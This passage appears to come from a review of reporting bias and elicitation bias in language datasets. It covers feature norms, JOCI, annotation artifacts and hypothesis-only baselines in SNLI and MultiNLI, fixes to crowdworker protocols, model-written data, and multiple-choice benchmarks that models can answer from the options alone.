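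Those 35 were base models, which have learned only to predict text, and the test again used the probability of a sentence. In *Is This Just Fantasy?*, Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025) instead studied the internal activity of such models, which can be written as a long list of numbers. They fed in matched sentences about, for example, chilling a drink with ice (probable), snow (improbable), fire (impossible) or yesterday (inconceivable), and recorded the activity at the final full stop. They subtracted the numbers for one category from those for another and averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction that separates the two categories. They then checked whether the same direction sorted new sentences correctly.

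In models with at least two billion parameters, directions in the models' internal representations distinguished every pair of categories the researchers could test at least as well as sentence probabilities did. This held even for misleading sentences from the same collection that Michaelov and colleagues used. A model can therefore contain information about what is possible that its sentence probabilities obscure. However, the researchers needed labelled sentences to find the directions, and they have only preliminary evidence that the models use them when producing text.

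### Tests on recent models

By late 2026, the evidence that large models overcome reporting bias was much stronger for the obvious properties of objects than for the likelihood of everyday events. *Hey, guess what* (Chi, Choi and colleagues, 2026), published that October, introduced a test built on 2,354 ordinary situations, most with one typical and one less typical continuation written by GPT-4o. For example, someone who thanks their boss may mean it or may be in tears. For each question, three people in the US rated how likely the continuation is in general. Models from five families also rated the continuations.

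The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Of 28 combinations of model and method, only OpenAI's GPT-5.4, set to reason before answering, scored above 0.4 on both typical and less typical continuations. It scored 0.43 on the typical ones and 0.51 on the less typical ones. Chi and colleagues conclude that people and models mostly do not share knowledge of what is typical.

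That may be too harsh, because kappa can be low even when agreement is high. Suppose people and a model each call 90% of the typical continuations likely. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so actual agreement of 90% gives a kappa of only 0.44. If each called half of them likely, the same kappa would mean 72% agreement. The majority view of three raters is also an uncertain standard for borderline cases.

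When the researchers placed the same situations in a short conversation between named people, every model setup except GPT-5.4 with reasoning changed more than a fifth of its answers for at least one kind of continuation. This result is harder to explain away than the first, but unstable answers and low agreement are not the same as reporting bias, because neither shows whether the errors lean towards newsworthy events.

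*Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), from the same month, bears more directly on reporting bias. It examines general statements such as "Tigers are striped" and "Mosquitoes carry malaria". Models rated how common each property is and how striking it is. Those with 7 to 9 billion parameters rated most of the properties as mildly striking, however common they were. Larger models, and those that reason before answering, rated common properties as clearly unremarkable. They could therefore distinguish a rare property from one too ordinary to mention, which word counts cannot do. The study compares a model's ratings only with each other, so it does not establish that the models are right about how common the properties are.

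### When the answer key comes from text

Shwartz and Choi's third test, on color, shows that a benchmark can itself contain reporting bias. They collected all the Wikipedia sentences in which a color word describes a noun, removed the color word, and used it as the reference answer. BERT and RoBERTa restored the missing word in 49% to 56% of 10,000 test sentences, and in 68% to 70% after further training on more than a million similar sentences. Shwartz and Choi call this encouraging, because exposure to the "truth" seems to correct the models, but they admit that this truth is itself biased towards the unusual. It includes phrases like "blue cat", and the most common color for bananas in the training sentences was green.

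If a model and the answer key both get "green" from the same kind of text, the wrong answer counts as correct, and a model that answers "yellow" loses the point. Paik and colleagues criticise the test for this reason, which is why they asked people for CoDa's colors.

In their visual study, Zhang and colleagues compiled one set of typical colors from Wikipedia and another from Visual Genome, a collection of photographs with objects and attributes labelled by people, and compared both with the human answers in CoDa. For single-color objects, the most common color in Wikipedia matched the human answer only 35.5% of the time, compared with 80.2% for the photographs. On a test of these objects that used Wikipedia's colors as the answer key, a model that always gave the human answer would score 35.5%, and a model that copied Wikipedia's counts would score 100%. Penguins, for example, are mismatched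 because their most common color in Wikipedia is blue, the result of a species called the "blue penguin" having its own article.

Whether such an answer key is wrong depends on the purpose of the test. If a sentence is about a blue cat, "blue" is the right word to restore, and a high score is good evidence that a model can predict Wikipedia text. It is a mistake to treat that score as a measure of knowledge about cats. HellaSwag, a widely used benchmark of everyday reasoning, has a similar difficulty. In an item that Michaelov and colleagues quote, a woman is trying to wash a dog. The reference answer is that she gets it wet and it runs away again, because the original video caption described that. One of the options marked wrong, that she gets into the bathtub with the dog, is also possible.

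An answer key that doesn't come from text can also have errors, but they are less likely to match the model's. For example, the typical mouse in Visual Genome is black because most mice in its photographs are computer mice, while CoDa's raters were thinking of the animal. Labels from another language model are riskier, since that model learned from much the same text. Chi and colleagues had people check pairs of continuations written by GPT-4o. In about a fifth of the pairs, the raters did not find the supposedly typical continuation more likely than the other one.

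## Elicitation bias as a narrow range of content

CoDa's raters gave a better answer about bananas than Wikipedia did, partly because of how the question was asked. They received a list of 11 colors and judged how common each one was. Asking them to write down facts about bananas would have collected only a small part of what they knew, because people can judge many more statements than they would think of writing. Elicitation bias, in its first sense, is the narrow range of content that results.

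### What people list and what they accept

Zhang and colleagues describe this problem in *Ordinal Common-sense Inference*, using evidence from psychology. Psychologists who study concepts collect feature norms, which are lists of the properties people write down when given a word such as "turtle". Ken McRae and three colleagues published the most widely used set in 2005, covering 541 animals, plants and objects. It does not include properties such as being larger than a tulip or moving faster than an infant, though people can confirm such facts when asked.

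The published norms make participants' lists look a little narrower than they were. McRae's group kept a feature only if at least 5 of 30 participants had produced it, as Devereux, Tyler and colleagues (2013) explain in *The Centre for Speech, Language and the Brain (CSLB) concept property norms*. Devereux and colleagues collected new norms from British participants and kept every feature that two or more people wrote. Under the stricter five-person rule, the new norms averaged 14.4 features per word, against 12.2 in the McRae norms for the same words.

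Their raw data for "turtle" include some rarer answers. Of the 30 participants, 23 wrote that a turtle has a shell and 18 that it swims, but only 3 wrote that it eats. Two mentioned its head, both to say that the head is small. As in ordinary text, people mentioned the head only when they had something to say about it.

To find out what people know beyond the features they list, some researchers add a verification step, in which they ask whether each feature listed for one word is also true of the others. In *Semantic Feature Verification in FLAN-T5*, Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers (2023) give the example that people don't typically list that tigers breathe, have DNA and are alive, although tigers share these features with other living things. But verification takes a lot of work, because every word has to be paired with every feature. The raters for one earlier set of norms saved time by skipping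 questions such as whether a tiger has wheels or a pillow has fur.

Language models can now do most of the work of checking which features apply to which words. For *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2025), 50 people listed features for 786 words, which gave about 20 features per word. Google's model FLAN-T5 then judged about 6.4 million other pairs of word and feature, and GPT-4o rechecked those that FLAN-T5 had accepted. This raised the average to about 700 features per word. Most people list a long neck as a feature of giraffes and swans and of little else, but when asked, they agree that a duck, a beer bottle and a cello have one too.

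The average of 700 looks too high. FLAN-T5 accepted 534,010 pairs, or about 680 per word, so the average could reach 700 only if GPT-4o rejected almost none of them. The researchers added GPT-4o as a second check because FLAN-T5 labels too many pairs "true". Even if half of the 700 were wrong, the remaining verified features would still outnumber the listed ones by more than 15 to 1.

The added features also fit how people judge similarity. The researchers picked 1,424 comparisons on which the original and extended lists disagreed, such as whether an accordion is more like a flute or a geyser. The majority of 31 people agreed with the extended lists 86% of the time.

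Language models also list far fewer features than they accept when asked. Given ordinary prompts to list features, like those in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023), GPT-3 produced about 26 features per item for 30 items. When asked about every feature on the combined list, it accepted about 260 per item. Replacing crowdworkers with a model may therefore leave the content just as narrow.

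### Letting a program propose and people judge

If people are better at judging inferences than at thinking of them, a program can do the proposing. Zhang and colleagues built a dataset on this principle, the JHU Ordinal Common-sense Inference corpus (JOCI). The raw material is Gigaword, a large archive of news text, and the procedure has five steps:

1. A program extracts simple statements from the news sentences, recording who does what to what.
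2. It removes the details, so that "a long, dark corridor" becomes "corridor" and "Mrs. MacReady" becomes "person". It assigns each noun its most common dictionary meaning, replaces the noun with a blank, and discards any resulting template that occurs only once for that meaning. This leaves 38 million templates, such as "person borrow ___ from library".
3. It selects properties for each noun. Some distinguish it from similar things, as borrowing from a library distinguishes books from magazines. Others are simply the most frequent, or follow from the noun's category, as when a book is a publication.
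4. It takes a sentence from an existing dataset as the context, picks a noun in it, and fills the noun into one of the templates selected for it.
5. Three crowdworkers rate how likely the new sentence is to be true during or shortly after the situation described, on a scale from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely). The middle rating becomes the reference answer.

These are some of the results:

| Rating | Context | Generated sentence |
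|---|---|---|
| 5, very likely | John was excited to go to the fair | The fair opens. |
| 4, likely | Today my water heater broke | A person looks for a heater. |
| 3, plausible | John's goal was to learn how to draw well | A person accomplishes the goal. |
| 2, technically possible | Kelly was playing a soccer match for her University | The University is dismantled. |
| 1, impossible | A woman dressed in denim sits among pigeons | People are made of the denim. |

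People who read about Kelly's soccer match can judge how likely it is that the university is dismantled, though hardly any of them would think of writing that. Judging is also cheap and quick, and the crowdworkers rated about 50,000 examples at an average of two cents and 21 seconds each. They marked about a quarter of the generated sentences as making no sense, and the researchers removed those.

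To see whether the method widened the range, Zhang and colleagues had crowdworkers rate sentences from three elicited datasets on the same scale. The crowdworkers rated most of the options in COPA, a test of causes and effects, as plausible or likely, and almost none as impossible. In ROCStories, a collection of short stories by crowdworkers, a large share of the second and third sentences were rated merely plausible, as one would expect, since stories are dull when every next sentence is predictable. SNLI's ratings matched the instructions given to its writers, with entailed sentences mostly very likely, neutral ones mostly plausible, and contradictions either impossible or only technically possible. JOCI has many examples at all five levels.

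This comparison measures variety in likelihood, not subject matter, so a dataset entirely about dogs could still have equal numbers of examples at all five levels. Some of JOCI's spread also comes from clumsy sentences its program generated, such as "People are made of the denim", which add to the impossible category without testing much common sense. When the program worked from a noun's category, most of its sentences were either very likely or impossible.

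Zhang and colleagues also trained a simple statistical model to predict the ratings, once on SNLI's elicited sentences and once on sentences that the program had generated for the same captions. The correlation between predicted and actual ratings was 0.40 for the elicited sentences and 0.27 for the generated ones. They attribute the difference to the greater variety of the generated sentences. But the correlation would also be lower if the generated sentences were harder to interpret, so variety may not be the whole explanation.

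The two kinds of sentence also differ in what makes them predictable. Removing the measures of how closely a sentence resembles its caption lowered the correlation from 0.40 to 0.16 for the elicited sentences, but only from 0.27 to 0.20 for the generated ones. The SNLI crowdworkers evidently stayed close to the caption, and how close they stayed is related to how likely their sentences are.

JOCI still contains elicited text. Its contexts are Flickr30k captions and opening sentences from ROCStories, all of which people wrote on request. Of its roughly 33,000 generated sentences, about 1,200 came from a neural network trained on SNLI's entailed sentences. The method therefore avoids elicitation only in the second sentence of most pairs.

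### Stereotypes in invented sentences

A request to make something up can also fill a dataset with material that nobody asked for. Rudinger and colleagues looked for stereotypes in SNLI by checking which words in the hypotheses go with which words in the captions. Their measure, pointwise mutual information (PMI), compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

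PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Here a is a word in a caption and b is a word in a hypothesis written for that caption. Suppose one in 100 of these word pairs has "women" as a and one in 10,000 has "gossip" as b. If the two words were unrelated, they would form one pair in a million. If they actually form eight in a million, the ratio is 8 and the PMI is log 8, or 3 in base 2. A PMI of 0 means the words occur together exactly as often as they would by chance.

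Rudinger and colleagues ignored word pairs that occurred fewer than five times and tested the rest for statistical significance, correcting for the large number of comparisons. The words most strongly associated with "women" include "husbands" and "gossip", and those for "woman" include "hairdresser". For "men" they include "workers", "computers" and "engineers". For "girls" they include "cheerleaders" and "gymnasts", and for "boys", "fighting" and "league". PMI favors rare words, so misspellings such as "wemon" also rank near the top, and a high score does not mean a word is common in the dataset.

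The gender stereotypes seemed strongest in the neutral sentences, the ones that might be true. Rudinger and colleagues suggest that asking for such a sentence constrains the writer least and so encourages stereotyped answers. The neutral sentences also deserve more weight because the writer supplies something that the caption does not settle. An entailed sentence has to follow from the caption, so if "computers" is associated with "men" in the entailed sentences, the captions probably described men with computers.

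In some pairs, the stereotype clearly came from the crowdworker. One caption describes an African American man looking at butchered meat on a rack outside a building, and the crowdworker's false caption is "A black man is in jail". For a caption about Muslim worshipers marching towards Mecca, someone wrote "The Muslims are terrorists" as a sentence that might be true. Other crowdworkers wrote slurs. These examples prove that the request allowed such material, but a handful of pairs out of 570,000 can't show how common it is.

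Lists for race and nationality were less stereotyped and often consisted of the names of other groups, because crowdworkers who needed a false caption had replaced one group with another. Rudinger and colleagues caution that weaker results for these categories don't mean the stereotypes are absent. Gender is easy to see in a photograph, so captions mention it often, while other categories may have too few examples to measure.

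### Asking for what people leave out

Better instructions can remove some of this narrowness. The captioning experiment by Kamath and colleagues used four sets of instructions for the same 100 photographs. Three came from the existing datasets COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for position, number, negation and time. Negation and time appeared in about half the captions once the instructions asked for them. The table gives the percentage of captions with each kind of content, as counted by hand.

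| Content | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 | PixMo | Kamath and colleagues' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Number | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Time | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The instructions for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo called for the number of objects and their positions, and the resulting captions included more of both than COCO's did. The instructions did not call for time, and the captions included almost nothing about it. The researchers' own instructions did no better than those two on position and number. With 100 captions in each group, though, a gap such as 14 against 21 could easily be chance, while the jump from 2 to 52 could not.

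Making people write more does not have the same effect; they add more of what they were already inclined to include. When Kamath and colleagues required at least 50 words per caption but otherwise kept COCO's instructions, 10 of 50 captions mentioned position and 25 mentioned a number, roughly double the earlier rates, but none contained a negation or a reference to time.

Elicited text is also not always narrower than text from the web. The researchers estimate that 3.7% of COCO's captions describe a spatial relation and 10.4% count something, compared with 0.1% and 1.7% of the web captions in LAION-2B. Negation is equally rare in both, at 0.1%. The comparison is rough because the collections contain different pictures, but a plain request to describe a photograph seems to have brought out more about position and number than people offer unprompted. Many web captions contain the right words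 without the content, such as "under" in "jeans under $25".

### Do better requests lead to better models?

Kamath and colleagues also tested whether models learn what captions leave out. They compared 32 versions of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, trained on 80 million to 2 billion captioned images. More data and larger models did not improve the scores for position or time. Counting improved, but so slowly that reaching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computing.

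The models did worst on negation. They had to choose among four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", only one of which was true. Random guessing would score 25%, but the listed CLIP models scored between 11% and 16%. They ignored the "not" and tended to choose the false captions, which named an attribute visible in the picture.

Stronger models did better, though unevenly. OpenAI's o1 scored 97.6% on position and 64.7% on negation, while GPT-4o scored 91.5% and 22.2%. These models date from 2024 and are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores do not show what current systems can do. Kamath and colleagues note that a trend fitted to smaller models may not hold at much larger scales. Their counts of what people write do not depend on any model, so they remain good evidence.

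Kamath and colleagues also tested a CLIP model trained with additional captions translated from other languages. It did worse on three of the four tests and slightly better on negation. They conclude that speakers of all languages leave these things out, which is plausible but a lot to infer from one small model.

The evidence that better instructions improve models is weaker than the evidence that they change captions. The researchers lacked the resources to collect a large training set with the new instructions, so they further trained an existing model, LLaVA-1.5, on 26,000 examples. Of these, 39% involved counting, the same share as in the captions their instructions had produced. The model's counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. When they instead trained it on the same number of examples with 6.9% involving counting, the score rose to 50.7%.

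The extra counting examples improved performance by about four points. But they came from an existing set of counting questions, and LLaVA-1.5's own instructions had produced nearly as much counting (38%) as the new ones. The researchers did not run the equivalent experiment for negation or time, where their instructions had made a larger difference.

Asking for missing content also recovers only what the person asking knows is missing. Asking for number and position did not elicit more about time, and Kamath and colleagues needed a theory of conversation to decide what to ask for. JOCI's program doesn't need a list of what is missing, because it combines nouns and properties that nobody would have thought to put together. However, it can't propose a property that the news never mentions. The crowdworkers' ratings correct the program's estimate of how likely an inference is, but they can't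 add inferences it failed to generate.

### Overlap with reporting bias

Much of what elicited text lacks is also missing from ordinary text. People rarely write that a turtle has a head, either in a newspaper or on a psychologist's form, and COCO's caption writers left out negation as consistently as people writing on the web. Both kinds of writer probably leave out what a reader would take for granted.

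Reporting bias makes typical things look rare, but elicitation bias can make stereotypes look common when people are asked to invent something that might be true. Journalists who expect nurses to be women rarely write that a nurse is a woman. A crowdworker who has to make up a detail about a nurse has only expectations to go on, and is likely to write them down.

Reporting bias and elicitation bias also differ in how researchers can measure and correct them. Researchers seldom have the real-world frequencies needed to measure reporting bias, but they can measure how narrow the range of elicited content is by comparing what people write with what they accept when asked. If the range is too narrow, a dataset builder can change the request, but cannot ask the journalists behind an archive to add what they left out.

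Extracting items from that archive therefore avoids crowdworkers' stereotyped inventions but keeps journalists' omissions. Zhang and colleagues recognised this when they planned JOCI. They considered cloze queries, which a program can make in very large numbers by deleting words from documents, and rejected them because they wanted inferences that are often true but not stated in any document. Two years later, Zhang and Van Durme built ReCoRD with others. It consists entirely of cloze queries, so unstated knowledge can be used only as a step towards an answer, as it is with "Taurus".

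## Elicitation bias as clues to the answer

A crowdworker who needs a false caption for a picture of a dog can simply write about a cat. If many workers do the same, "cat" becomes a sign that the answer is "contradiction". Clues like this are called annotation artifacts, and they are the second form of elicitation bias.

In 2018, Gururangan and colleagues looked for these clues in SNLI and in MultiNLI, a later dataset whose premises come from fiction, letters, telephone conversations and other sources. Their hypothesis-only classifier, which used only single words and pairs of neighboring words, scored 67% on SNLI and about 53% on MultiNLI, where always choosing the most common label scores about 35%.

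The SNLI sentences for the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock" show the habits that led to these scores.

| Label | Sentence | Habit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | There are at least three people on a loading dock. | Make the description vaguer |
| Neutral | A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family. | Add a purpose |
| Contradiction | A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks. | Add a negation |

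To write a true sentence, workers often replaced "guitar" with "instrument" or an exact number with "some". To write one that might be true, they added something the caption leaves open, such as a reason or an adjective like "tall" or "sad". To write a false one, they could use a negative word such as "nobody", or use "sleeping", which contradicts almost any activity.

Length is a clue too, because adding a detail makes a sentence longer and removing one makes it shorter. The median neutral hypothesis in SNLI has nine words, while 60% of the entailed ones have seven or fewer. Some workers seem to have just deleted words from the caption. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also occurs in the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. Even the most predictive words are fairly rare, so the classifier must have combined many weak clues.

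Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which this classifier got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three full models, which received both sentences, scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy items and 72.7% on the hard ones. Its overall score of 86.5% therefore overstates how well it handled pairs without a helpful clue. The researchers also conclude that such models rely heavily on the clues, but this is less certain. Because the clues misled the classifier on the hard items, a model that used only the clues would have got most of them wrong, whereas this one got most of them right. Hard items may also include more pairs that are difficult for other reasons.

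*Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* compares datasets made in different ways. These are five of its ten:

| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Most common label | Hypothesis-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MultiNLI | Crowdworkers wrote them | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | A program filled templates from existing annotations | 65.4% | 86.6% |
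| JOCI | Programs generated them and people rated them | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| SICK | Rules changed existing sentences and people rated the pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |

A hypothesis-only model's gain over the baseline is largest on SNLI. Its gain on SPR is about as large as on MultiNLI, even though no crowdworker wrote SPR's hypotheses. One SPR hypothesis is "The judge was aware of the dismissing", and anyone can guess that a judge is aware of a dismissal. JOCI's "People are made of the denim" is impossible in any context. A hypothesis-only score above the baseline can therefore reflect general knowledge as well as writing habits.

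### The task, the examples and the writer

Some clues come from the writing task itself, regardless of who does it. *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style* (Schwartz, Sap and colleagues, 2017) showed this with the story cloze task, in which a model reads four sentences of a story and chooses between two endings. In one story, John acts silly to impress a woman at work. She tells him to grow up, and he confesses that he wanted her to like him. In the right ending, she is charmed and gives him another chance, while in the wrong one he is happy about being rejected.

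The same crowdworker wrote both endings to a story, so differences between writers could not reveal the right one. The dataset's builders had also tried nine simple methods, and all did little better than chance. But Schwartz and colleagues trained a classifier that ignored the story and chose the right ending 72.4% of the time, 2.3 points below the best published system. It used the length of each ending, short sequences of letters, and word patterns in which labels such as "noun" or "verb" replaced most of the content words.

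Wrong endings were slightly shorter, with fewer pronouns and more negative words such as "hates". The researchers attribute these differences to style, and note that deceptive writing has some of the same features. Words like "hates" also carry content, so style may not fully explain the differences, but either way the classifier didn't need the story.

Even being asked for a sensible ending affects how people write. Original endings, by people who had written the whole story, averaged 11 words, while right endings, written for someone else's story, averaged 8.75. The classifier told the two apart 68.5% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

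The examples in a task's instructions are another source of patterns. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) compared the instructions for 14 datasets with the items that crowdworkers then wrote. On average, the most common wording in a dataset's examples occurred in 73% of the examples and 61% of the finished items. For MC-TACO, a dataset about time, all three examples of questions about how long events last began with "how long", and 87.6% of the resulting questions follow the same pattern.

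These averages probably overstate the influence of the examples, because for several datasets the pattern is just "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did", which is how many English questions begin. A small experiment with ten graduate students provides better evidence. When the instructions for MC-TACO's duration questions included examples, 68% of the students' questions used "how long", compared with 38% without them. For Quoref, a dataset about what words such as "she" refer to, the share of questions that asked for a name was 32% with examples and 8% without. The examples clearly had an effect, but they don't account for all of the repeated wording in the duration questions.

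A repeated opening can make a test easier for a model trained on similar items, though it doesn't reveal an answer the way "nobody" does in SNLI. On seven of the datasets, smaller models averaged 56.4 points out of 100 on test items with the common pattern and 52.4 on the rest. For larger models the difference was only 1.4 points.

Individual writers also have habits, which matter most when a few people write most of a dataset. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) told a model who had written each item. Although the correct answer doesn't depend on the writer, accuracy rose from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions, and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. It also rose from 53.6% to 55.3% on CommonsenseQA, but that gain could be due to chance.

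A model can sometimes identify who wrote an item without being told. Geva and colleagues trained one to recognize the most productive writers from their items, and it did so well for CommonsenseQA but poorly for MultiNLI. The difference may be due to the size of the datasets and how many people wrote them. OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA are small, and a few people wrote most of their items, whereas MultiNLI has 380 writers and about 400,000 items.

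A model can score considerably higher when it has trained on items by the same writers. When Geva and colleagues tested a model on OpenBookQA items by five people whose work it had not seen in training, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random selection of the same size. To check whether some people wrote harder questions, they moved up to 30% of the items by individual writers in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA into the training data. Accuracy on each writer's remaining items rose by 10 to 20 points, which would not happen if the items were just difficult. Geva and colleagues recommend using different writers for the training and test items. This removes the advantage of having trained on a particular writer's items, but not the clues that all writers leave, such as negations.

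### Repairs to crowd writing

One way to reduce clues to the answer is to control which words people use. Han, Kim and Oh (2020), in *Reducing Annotation Artifacts in Crowdsourcing Datasets for Natural Language Processing*, required each sentence to include a word that workers rarely used for that label. This cut a hypothesis-only model's lead over guessing from 18.9 points to 9.7. But the average time to write 45 sentences rose from under 24 minutes to over 53, and some workers said the task was sometimes impossible. When workers could choose from five words, the average time was 38.5 minutes and the lead was 11.1 points. Each version of the task had only 15 workers, so the exact figures are uncertain.

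Parrish, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?*, banned words instead. They collected about 3,500 sentence pairs a week for five weeks. After each round, linguists examined the results and updated a list of banned words for each label. By the end, false sentences could not contain "no", "never", "only", "all" and some other words. Workers could also earn a bonus for meeting a challenge, such as using none of the main words in the premise.

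Hypothesis-only accuracy was lower than in a comparison group without linguists, though still above chance. Models given both premise and hypothesis scored about five points lower on the new pairs, so the test was harder. Bad labels are unlikely to explain the drop, because the researchers tested only on pairs whose labels other workers had confirmed. Including the linguists' time, each pair cost 31% more. A chatroom where workers could question the linguists raised the extra cost to 58.5% and brought no measurable benefit.

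A different approach is to change what workers start from. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman, Palomaki and colleagues (2020) tried several versions of the writing task and collected 8,500 pairs with each. They measured how well a hypothesis-only model did on each dataset. They also gave a full model extra training on each dataset and measured its average score on a separate collection of language tests. Without the extra training, that average was 67.3.

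| What workers received | Hypothesis-only accuracy | Average on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| A sentence and three empty boxes | 57.9% | 72.2 |
| A paragraph and three empty boxes | 48.3% | 70.3 |
| A sentence and three boxes containing a similar sentence | 45.1% | 70.3 |
| A sentence and three boxes containing a copy of it | 40.4% | 69.6 |

Editing a copy works well because the three hypotheses share most of their words. One worker made a contradiction by changing "promote" to "demote", and neither word signals a particular label. But all the researchers' changes to the task made the data less useful for training. They suggest that starting with an empty text box encourages creativity, and that this benefit outweighs some artifacts. They accept that their changes may help with test sets, which are meant to measure a skill.

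Workers can also label existing sentences instead of writing new ones. Vania, Chen and Bowman (2020), in *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples*, used a program to find pairs of similar sentences in news and Wikipedia, which crowdworkers then labelled. On the paired news sentences, a hypothesis-only model scored 38.8%, below the 44.3% from always choosing the most common label. On hypotheses that workers had written for news sentences, it scored 47.8%, above the 38.1% from always choosing the most common label.

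However, the paired news items still contained a clue to the answer in the words shared by the premise and hypothesis, which a hypothesis-only model can't detect. In the paired news test items, entailed sentences shared 69% of their words with the premise on average, and the others about 21%. In the written items, the figures were 23% and 14%. A model could therefore do well on the paired items by counting shared words. Pairing produced twice as many pairs as writing for the same money. But a model trained on the paired news sentences averaged 52.8% on nine test sets, compared with 56.6% for one trained on the written sentences. With Wikipedia sentences, the two methods gave almost the same scores. The test sets from this study had fewer than 250 items each, so small differences mean little.

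Other repairs use a model to find items that are too easy. For *Adversarial NLI* (2019), crowdworkers tried to write hypotheses that a model would get wrong, over three rounds. The researchers then trained one model on complete pairs, which scored 71.3%, 43.3% and 43.0% on the three rounds, and another on hypotheses alone, which scored 51.0%, 42.6% and 41.5%. The hypotheses therefore still contained clues to the answer. In the last two rounds the premise barely helped, which the researchers take as a sign that the items are difficult. The low scores are partly due to the method, since the workers were looking for sentences that fool such models.

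A dataset builder can also use machine filtering, often called adversarial filtering, to discard easy items afterwards. Gururangan and colleagues point out that this can create new clues. If a builder removes every contradiction that contains "no", then "no" becomes a sign that the answer is not "contradiction". Filtering also removes good items, such as those that test whether a model knows that a dog is an animal. The problem is the uneven distribution of clues across labels rather than any single item, so Gururangan and colleagues suggest balancing the clues instead.

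GoldenSwag, a corrected selection of items from the everyday reasoning test HellaSwag, shows how hard it is to remove clues. Models that see only the options, and haven't been trained for this task, do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag. But in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pick the correct option from patterns in the options alone, and it scored 93% on GoldenSwag, compared with 87% on HellaSwag.

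### Replacing crowdworkers with models

Replacing human workers with a language model can make the clues stronger, even though the model never gets tired. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) tested hypotheses that GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B had written from SNLI's instructions. BERT classifiers trained only on these hypotheses reached 86% to 96% accuracy, compared with 72% on the human-written ones.

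Wrong labels do not explain this. Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand and agreed with 94.3% of the labels for GPT-4, 89.7% for Llama and 83.7% for Mistral, compared with 92.7% for SNLI. But GPT-4's hypotheses were much more alike than those the crowdworkers wrote for SNLI. The phrase "swimming in a pool" occurs more than 10,000 times in GPT-4's roughly 134,000 training hypotheses, and "sitting on a bench" occurs about as often in Mistral's. A simple classifier that used only ten words scored over 60% on each model's hypotheses, but on SNLI it barely beat always guessing the most common label.

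SNLI's many writers had different habits. A dataset from one model and one prompt is more like the work of a single person, so a classifier can learn its patterns more easily. GPT-4's patterns also resembled the crowdworkers'. A classifier trained on SNLI's human-written hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, compared with 72% on SNLI itself. Copying is unlikely to explain this, because GPT-4's sentences had few words in common with the SNLI sentences for the same captions.

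These models date from 2023, and Proebsting and Poliak deliberately did not filter the output, so newer models with varied prompts might do better. The researchers recommend thorough quality control.

### Answering without the question

Multiple-choice tests have the same weakness, because someone has to invent the wrong options. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the answer options without the questions, with the following results.

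| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (questions from many subjects) | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions) | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 (common misconceptions) | 50% | 83% |

MMLU includes questions from exams for people, while MMLU-Pro adds wrong options written by GPT-4 Turbo. Accuracy exceeds chance by more on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, which suggests that model-written options are easier to recognize. A model wrote both the questions and the options for an imitation of MMLU, and the trained model scored 61% on it without seeing the questions.

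These scores show how much information the options contain, but models that take the tests normally have no such training. Without it, Qwen3-4B scored 23% on MMLU-Pro's options, but stronger models do well. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the options from three benchmarks, and all scored well above chance. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science.

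Chandak and colleagues accept that a model may not use the shortcut when it has the whole question, a caveat that also applies to hypothesis-only scores. Balepur and colleagues add that answering from the options alone can require knowledge. They studied 180 explanations from three models that had received only ARC's options. Some of the reasoning was shallow, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts, ruled out false statements or tried to work out the missing question. When a model guessed the question and answered correctly, its guess matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time, compared with 9% when it answered incorrectly.

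This evidence has limits, since a model's written explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The model may also have seen the questions in training, although none of the guesses repeated a question exactly. Even an item that requires knowledge can be flawed. One question asked whether a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan or a glass bottle would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, which gives off heat. Without seeing the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly chose the engine because it was the only option not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model no longer answered correctly.

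Comparing scores with and without the question helps show how serious the problem is. On ARC and MMLU, the question made a large difference, so the models were not relying on the options alone. On SuperGPQA, GPT-5 Mini and two other models did almost as well without the question when they answered immediately, so their scores with the question could also come largely from the options. The question made more of a difference when they reasoned first.

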